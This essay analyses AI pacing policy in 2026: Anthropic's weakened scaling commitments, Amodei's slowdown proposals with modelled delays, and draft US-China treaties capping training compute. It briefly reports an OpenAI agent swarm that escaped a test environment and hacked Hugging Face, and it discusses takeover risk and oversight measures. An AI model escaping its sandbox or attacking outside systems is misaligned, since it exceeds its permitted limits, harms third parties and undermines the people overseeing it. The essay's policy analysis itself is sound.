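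Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also faced a measurement problem, since it says it can't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

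Some conditional promises to delay remain. They apply to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
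| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, have contained the risk | To match their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| Anything else | No delay |

Anthropic is in the bottom row whenever it is uncertain about its rivals. It would need unusually good information to be in either of the other rows, and it admits that it often won't have enough. American and Chinese developers hide their best models from one another, so Anthropic will probably be in the bottom row most of the time.

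Version 3.1 of Anthropic's scaling policy, in April, made clear that the company could still pause whenever it chose. By July the policy added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover. The July revision of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also redefined the threshold for automated research, for the second time since February. The threshold is now met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to, as long as the doubling plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

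METR estimated that autumn that progress at Anthropic had accelerated about 1.9-fold, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. In November the company announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The old promise might therefore have been tested within a year of its removal. The 2025 policy used an earlier baseline for the pace of progress, so METR's figure doesn't show that Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. If Anthropic had crossed it, the company would have needed security against hostile states, which Parrack doubts American developers are on course to achieve.

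### Whether Anthropic should have kept its promise

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February rewrite.

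*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, Nate Soares, who runs MIRI and wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing that it should pause. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic should have kept the promise.

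It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but not that it did so "quietly", since it published the new policy with its reasons and a list of changes. Amending the policy didn't break a rule either, because the 2023 version allowed amendments with the board's approval after consultation with an outside trust. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic had mentioned substantial loosening only as a response to an extreme emergency, and then loosened the policy because of a situation that it said had not happened. The governance section of the 2026 policy also omits the promise to keep the company's finances ready for a pause. Nine months later Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from investors. That money could pay for a long pause, but many of the investors presumably expect growth.

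Anthropic's defenders have a good case, at least against a long pause by one company. American developers have taken the lead from one another within months, so rivals would soon have overtaken Anthropic if it had paused. They could then have hired its staff and taken its customers. If those rivals were less careful than Anthropic, the pause might not have made the world any safer.

Amodei also says a leading company can push others to act more responsibly, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, it tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's scaling policy is some evidence for his view. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, safety frameworks like it have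 served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and laws can bind careless rivals that a company's own promise can't.

But if other developers copied the policy when it included a promise to pause, they may also copy the promise's removal. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no test for deciding this. The company may still choose to hold back, as it did when it delayed a training run that November, but rivals cannot plan on it doing so again because it has not promised to.

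The conditional promises could work better if every leading developer made them and could show it was keeping them. Otherwise the companies remain in a trust dilemma. If each waits for strong evidence about the others and none provides it, they all continue development. Anthropic's risk reports and outside reviews could give rivals some of that evidence.

OpenAI's promise dealt well with uncertainty about who would build advanced AI first, but it depended on knowing when that would happen and on OpenAI's own opinion of which rivals were careful. Anthropic's promise did not require knowing when, because a test result would start the pause at any time. Anthropic then abandoned it because a rival might be less careful, although Anthropic had not yet had to pause and could not point to a rival that had made this necessary.

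## The company slowdown of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Leaders of three rival developers had endorsed it by that evening. His second essay, in November, gave waiting times in days, so researchers could calculate how much delay he was proposing and compare it with the American companies' lead.

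### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that AI could advance faster than people could learn to understand and control it.

His other reason was the incident with OpenAI's swarm of agents. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) recounts how the agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small. But Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not present this timing as a calculation. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, so he asked every frontier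 developer to act as if this one had happened to it.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outsiders, such as METR's staff, roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
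- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

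Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators alone do not slow anything down, but the other two steps depend on them, because a company that cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down has little reason to do so itself.

### How the other companies replied

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed an hour and a half later and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was right but the details needed work.

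Some other companies were less enthusiastic. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but did not want "a handful of entities" to control the process. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing AI safely but thought Anthropic increased the danger by treating Claude too much like a person. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chip sales a slowdown might reduce, said market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws".

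The endorsements committed nobody to a particular speed. Altman expected progress to stay rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", and outsiders can't observe how fast it could have been. OpenAI had also started holding back before the essay appeared. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. The day before the essay, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI had too much safety work to sell shares that year. These decisions are therefore weak evidence that restraint at one company leads others to follow. OpenAI's promise about evaluators is better evidence, because OpenAI made it in response to Anthropic's, within hours.

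David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would let China catch up. He also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the companies only wanted regulation that favoured them.

### The November proposals

Amodei set out five principles for a law. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI.

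This last principle is the most specific. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to do minor jobs in AI development, such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, an AI might build its successor, which builds its own successor, without anyone understanding the process. He thinks no company should let this happen. To prevent it, he proposes that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

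Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The company's other research continued.

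Amodei still opposes a full pause. He worries about authoritarian states, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that companies can build it safely.

If a waiting period covers only models that are "significantly" better, a company could avoid it by making a series of small improvements. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up. The wait would begin when the developer sent an auditor a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and until it ended the developer could use that version only for safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime. annawang decided against stopping it because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and because better methods would pile up unused.

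The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public. The argument, as explained in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), is that using a powerful model to build its successor is more dangerous than letting customers use it, so a company that does not trust a model with customers should not trust it with research. This rule would also make the race easier to see, because nobody could build on a secret model for long. But rivals could copy each new model by distillation sooner, so the leader might lose some of its lead.

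### How much delay the measures buy

During a 60-day wait, research continues with the best model that has already completed its own wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If AI doubles the speed of research every six months, researchers whose AI is always two months out of date work at about 79% of the speed they could have reached. If AI doubles the speed of research every two months, they work at half that speed. The wait therefore slows research more when AI's contribution to research is growing faster. Slower research also makes the next model arrive later, so the delays accumulate.

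The AI Futures Project's model calculates the delay by comparing dates with and without the wait. Lifland gives the median delay to two of the group's milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher and the more broadly capable TED-AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
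|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays differ mainly because superintelligence arrives later than the first Superhuman AI Researcher, so more models have to wait before it and more delay builds up. By Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, but each day of a 60-day wait delays it by only 2.1.

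The six-week delay in pretraining has a much smaller effect. Lifland's median estimate is two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A single training run starts later, but researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use the improvements when it starts.

Lifland's figures for the longer wait are probably too high. They assume the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Both sets of estimates come from versions of the same model, so their similarity does not show that the model is right.

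Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions. A related model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much can depend on one assumption. It divides research taste into two skills: judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, and judging whether a better test score means that an AI model is more useful. The first skill is easier for AI to practise because the full-scale result soon shows whether it was right. If AI improves at both equally fast, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, TED-AI arrives 20 months later, in February 2029. That gap is almost five times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait.

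A waiting period doesn't require anyone to know when advanced AI will arrive. A company loses little by working with a slightly older model if AI speeds up research only slowly, but much more if research accelerates sharply. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, lists this as an advantage, because people who doubt that research will accelerate sharply have less reason to object.

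In a simpler calculation, Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. If each is delayed by 14 days, the total is 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. He called his assumptions optimistic, including the one that no progress happens during the delays. By the same method, delays of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. That would reach the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, but only if research stopped completely during each delay. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not add that much time.

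But the waiting period was only one of his five principles. A government that could block dangerous models might delay them for years or not at all, depending on how it judged the risks, and no forecasting model can predict that.

The August proposals from the AI Futures Project were much stronger. One would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Another would require them to spend at least 70% of their compute running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research because regulators might not be able to tell it from other research. A company would gain little from passing off other research as safety research if its competitors could read it.

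A limit on compute slows research immediately, while a ban on recent models matters more once AI does much of the research. In late November, elifland and romeo (2026) thought, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, that compute limits were about as good as the ban or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best if politics allowed it.

### How long a leader can slow down alone

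Amodei accepted in September that the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down by themselves. If they delay by more than the length of that lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead.

Suppose the lead is between three and nine months, with every length equally likely. This range is an illustration, although many published estimates of the American lead fall within it. If the leader stops for T months while its rival continues at the same speed, the rival overtakes it whenever the lead is shorter than T. If T is between three and nine, the chance of that is (T − 3)/6.

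| Leader stops for | Chance that the rival passes | Average delay to the first advanced AI | Chance that the rival passes if it slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 3 months | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 5.25 months | 0% |
| 9 months | 100% | 6 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 100% | 6 months | 50% |

Slowing to half speed for twice as long gives the same results as stopping, as long as the rival does not slow down.

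The third column assumes that if the rival overtakes the leader, it finishes first, so continuing the stop after that does not delay advanced AI further. Extending the stop from six months to nine therefore adds only three weeks of delay on average, while the leader's chance of being overtaken doubles from 50% to 100%.

The last column applies if the rival depends on the leader for half of its progress, for example by copying. In that case, a six-month stop would be safe, a one-year stop would still be a gamble, and after 18 months the rival would certainly have passed the leader.

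A leader that knew the exact length of its lead could use all of it, six months on average, but one that knows only the range can safely stop for just three. If the range were one to 11 months, the average lead would still be six months, but the safe stop would shrink to one. A cautious leader would therefore gain several months for safety work by learning its rival's true position, though this is hard when the rival may have an unreleased model.

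By the same method, if the United States alone adopted the 60-to-90-day wait, it would lose 3.5 to 5 months of its lead by the time of TED-AI, so the chance that China would reach TED-AI first would be between 8% and 33%. With the 14-day wait, it would lose about a month, less than the shortest lead in the range. These figures assume that the lead would otherwise stay the same length, which is far from certain if AI takes over more of the research.

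A single company can wait for less time than its country can without losing its lead, because its nearest rival is probably also American. Leads among American developers have sometimes lasted only weeks, so Anthropic might lose first place even during the 14-day wait. This helps explain why Amodei wants the longer wait to be law and has not adopted it at Anthropic alone. Häggström objects that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. But if another company is four weeks behind and just as dangerous, Anthropic can delay the outcome by only four weeks on its own, unless its example persuades the others to wait too.

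### Whether to pause first

Amodei's "year or two" is longer than any lead in the example. To get it, he would need China to slow down too, or the United States to lengthen its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks America has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter control of chip exports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks even the best safety practices Anthropic encourages others to copy are woefully inadequate.

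The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too short. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because he doubts anyone is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. In August the group gave an example with illustrative numbers, in which a full-speed race carried a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and careful American regulation that kept the country ahead of China reduced this to about 40%. The example shows why the group thinks domestic pacing isn't enough and wants an international agreement.

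Its plan to pause first and then negotiate uses up the lead during the talks. In the example above, China would have no chance of passing the United States for the first three months, but an even chance of having done so after six. The plan allows for this by having the United States resume development if China seemed determined to race. But the Chinese negotiators would know this, and could gain just by prolonging the talks.

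*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that a company should stop whatever its rivals do. If there is no global pause, Alexander would have the leading companies that take alignment seriously stop together at the last possible moment, when they had AI on the brink of superintelligence to help with alignment research. They would stop for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues. The companies would have to recognise the last possible moment when it came, which is hard without knowing how close superintelligence is. If Meta stayed out and was close behind, the joint lead might be much shorter than the American lead over China.

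Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause alone and resume if nobody followed. It would stop trying to make its models more capable and move the staff to alignment and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which would be much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. In the example, a two-month trial would leave the company with one to seven months of its lead.

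Whether the trial is worth it depends mostly on how likely others are to follow. If success would bring five years of slowdown and only total time matters, giving up two months is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 3%. If a month of lead is worth five times as much at the end, as Alexander's argument might suggest, the chance must be above about 17%. Alexander describes the added chance of a global pause as infinitesimal or even zero. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, since no leading developer has tried such a pause.

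Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do is always easier to get from a company than an actual pause. To keep the promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies rarely do. The remaining promises to delay in Anthropic's scaling policy have the same problem.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. He argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise any part that gets in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without that power would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before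 Enron's collapse.

The evaluators' pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees they work beside earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in the company.

Karpf's objection applies better to the present arrangement than to the law Amodei proposed two months later. Under that law, the government would require evaluators and could block models, states could add stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. But Congress has not passed such a law, so Anthropic still decides what its evaluators may publish, as it did with METR's report, and can end its 14-day experiment whenever it likes.

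The other bosses' proposals only partly avoid this problem. Hassabis wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The industry would fund it so that it could afford skilled staff and enough compute for large tests. That would help with pay, but it wouldn't make the body independent of the industry. Musk suggested letting competitors examine each new model for a week or two before its release. They would understand the technology and have good reason to look for faults, but they would also have reason to exaggerate what they found. They would also learn from each inspection how far behind they were.

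## Treaties to halt superintelligence, and the talks between the United States and China

A company that slows down alone has to guess which rivals might overtake it. Governments could avoid guessing by signing a treaty that restricts what every builder needs, which at present is thousands of specialised chips and people who know how to train large models on them. Scher and colleagues point out that few companies make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the memory market. Inspectors who watch those factories don't need to know whether the next builder will be Anthropic, Moonshot or a company that doesn't exist yet.

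*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft treaty, which borrows from those on nuclear and chemical weapons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in a statement that did not explain how to enforce one. The following month, Scher and colleagues published a much more detailed draft treaty of 15 articles to show what such a ban could look like.

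### What the 2025 draft would restrict

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting the number of operations in a training run.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer shows inspectors its code and data beforehand and uses only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree |
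| More than 10^24 | Banned |

The ban would start at a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used for R1. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. A technical body could make exceptions for technologies such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a registered facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so people with fewer chips than the limit could not easily break the ban.

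Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do the same work with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also ban work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the halt last.

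Unlike the six-month pause, the treaty would have no fixed end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had succeeded for years and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. That could take decades, so the treaty would have to survive many changes of government.

### Whether each side could catch the other cheating

Inspectors would have to check that registered chips were doing only permitted work and that nobody had hidden others. The first job is easier, since inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training a model much more than running one, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. Chips that reliably report their own use might take another two to five years to develop,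 so Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site until those chips are ready.

Hidden chips are harder to deal with. The table shows their judgement of how easily governments could find a data centre, alongside the time its chips would need for training runs of two sizes.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | May be quite low | 4 months | 32 years |
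| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours | 12 days |

The last column matters because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's disclosure that December. A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could break the treaty's cap in under two weeks but would need up to three years to match one of those training runs. With 10,000 chips, it would need at most four months. Whether the treaty can prevent a dangerous hidden project therefore depends heavily on whether governments can find sites with a few thousand chips. They could use sales records, power data, informers and their own spies.

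They could also monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people and keep track of where they work, and countries would offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers trying an unusual approach on ordinary computers could evade all these measures.

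The draft treaty would require a country to open a suspected site to a surprise inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, but a government might also use one to protect a military secret unrelated to AI. Even without an inspection, each country would have its own intelligence service and all the information collected by the technical body.

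If a country cheated, the others could demand more monitoring, make it give up chips, or impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, and the treaty's members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. Countries that never joined would face the same threat. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

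Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so a threat to attack would be much less credible against China, one of the two countries that matter most. They also mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions. They suggest that governments could add stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

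The inspections would give two governments a great deal of power over everyone's computing. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this power, but they expect worse without a treaty, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence.

### What a fixed cap allows after three years

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed cap looser every year. The table shows how many operations it would have taken to train the best legal model with the methods available when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, and the sixfold rate is Epoch AI's estimate.

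| Time since the treaty began | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

If the treaty began at the end of 2026 and methods kept improving sixfold a year, then by the end of 2029 developers could stay within the cap and still train models better than most of the Claude models released in 2026.

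The lower threshold would cause even more trouble. After three years at the sixfold rate, a run of 10^22 operations would produce a model that would have taken 2.2 × 10^24 at the start. Anyone with 16 chips could then spend a week training, without approval, a model that the treaty had originally banned. To prevent this, governments would have to divide every limit by 216. The cap would fall to less than 5 × 10^21 operations, and the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered would have less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Inspectors would then need to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

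They propose to stop the methods from improving. If the research limits cut the yearly improvement from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the cap would allow the equivalent of only 3.4 × 10^24 operations after three years. The best legal model would take about 11 years to reach the equivalent of 10^26, instead of two and a half. The cap itself would also slow improvement, because researchers often need large experiments to learn whether a method works at scale. But nobody has tried to stop a whole field like this, so the 1.5-fold rate is only an illustration. A single discovery as important as the transformer could also undo years of restraint.

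The technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, but after that both the United States and China would have to approve. A government that expected to gain from looser limits could refuse.

Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty on the assumption that people could safely keep running existing models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that any could contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that governments would have to control running models as well if AI began to automate research. If METR's guess about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration is right, the treaty might already need those controls.

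### Plan A and its hidden project

The AI Futures Project agrees that the United States and China should make a deal but doesn't want to freeze AI at its current level. In *AI 2040*, published on 9 July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call their proposal Plan A because they recommend it but do not predict it. In their scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

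In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side can destroy the other's compute, which gives both a reason to keep the deal.

The two countries then jointly raise the limit on AI's capabilities in the early 2030s. They stop in the middle of the decade, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to study alignment inside guarded data centres. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives three reasons for not waiting much longer. Arms agreements tend to collapse, better technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on modest computers, and somebody may be building AI in secret.

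The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% of its own, a covert project in the scenario would have about 500,000 H100s. The world had some 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of which were used for AI research. At the speeds used above, 500,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under three days. The project would therefore easily exceed the training compute of most of today's models, but it would have only about 1/200 of the compute the world had been using for research.

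The planners estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Some readers found this hard to believe, since superintelligence is only about a year away in the scenario when the deal takes effect, and the covert researchers could read everything the legal companies published. The estimate depends on how much research slows with fewer chips. Suppose the world would need one more year at full speed. If the speed of research is proportional to the square root of compute, a project with a 200th of the compute would need about 14 years. If it is proportional to the cube root, the project would need only about six years and could finish well before 2040. The planners disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario, and still consider their estimates very uncertain.

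Hiding so many chips would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues believe governments can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. If so, China would have to spread the chips over more than 50 smaller sites and keep every site secret for years. The planners think someone would very likely detect a project of that size. They also hope that by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring will let both countries rule out such a project.

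The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at under 10%. That estimate could hold even if inspectors missed far more than one project in ten. For example, a project with a 40% chance of staying hidden and a 20% chance of being fast enough if it did would succeed only 8% of the time. The planners conclude from the low figure that China would have no good reason to try. One reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China might sign the deal and cheat even if its secret project was likely to fail.

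This objection is weaker than it looks, because the deal would slow China's legal projects too, and China could benefit from slowing the leader without cheating. But a small chance of success might still not deter cheating if the penalty for getting caught were also small. A government might also want a hidden project as insurance in case the other side had one.

If the limit on legal AI is frozen for 15 years, even a slow covert project may eventually pass it. A rising limit makes this harder, because the project has to catch up with legal AI that keeps improving, and has far fewer chips to do it with.

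Plan A's openness helps anyone who cheats. The planners want most progress to come from extra compute, which a covert project would lack, and would steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy. They concede that a much more efficient method can't be withdrawn once someone publishes it. Some critics would rather ban researchers from sharing such discoveries, which is roughly what Szilard wanted in 1939. Such a ban would be harder to check than a limit on chips, but Plan A could fail if a single paper described a much more efficient method.

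If Plan A failed in the 2030s, the world could also be more dangerous than before. Dozens of companies would be near the frontier instead of a few, so it would be even harder to predict which of them would build superintelligence first, and harder still to get them all to stop.

Tóth Csaba, a reader of the plan, questions whether it is politically realistic. If American leaders believed that superintelligence was close and dangerous, he expects they would take over the AI companies, which the plan leaves in private hands. If they didn't believe it, he argues, they would have no reason to make a deal with China. A takeover would not rule out a deal and might make one easier to enforce. But he is right that the planners have thought much harder about chips than about how a president would come to share their view.

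### What the two governments have said and agreed

Neither government has proposed anything like these treaties. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, but Congress has not passed it. Even if it passed, it would not bind Chinese developers.

Three days after Amodei's first essay, Leicht and Singer wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that President Trump had indicated he was not interested in a coordinated slowdown. They also thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. David Sacks made the usual American objection, that China would catch up. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy.

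Americans fear that a slowdown would help China, while the Chinese fear that it would help the United States. Both could be right, because they have different slowdowns in mind. If only American companies slow down, China narrows the gap. Amodei, the best-known American advocate of pacing, proposes that the United States slow down while tightening its controls on chip exports. That may keep China behind for as long as the controls work, so the Chinese suspicion has some basis.

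A shared cap would answer the Chinese objection but strengthen the American one, because Chinese companies could continue until they reached the cap and American companies could not go beyond it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. Alexander expects China to accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. By the same reasoning, an American president would have to be much more worried about superintelligence than a Chinese leader would need to be to accept the same terms.

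Chinese officials may take the danger more seriously than the foreign ministry's reply suggested. On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers think it gives only the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI rapidly improving itself.

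Chinese companies appear less worried. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect human-level AI but do not yet expect superintelligence. If so, they may see little reason to make concessions to prevent it. Singer thinks Beijing's position could change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

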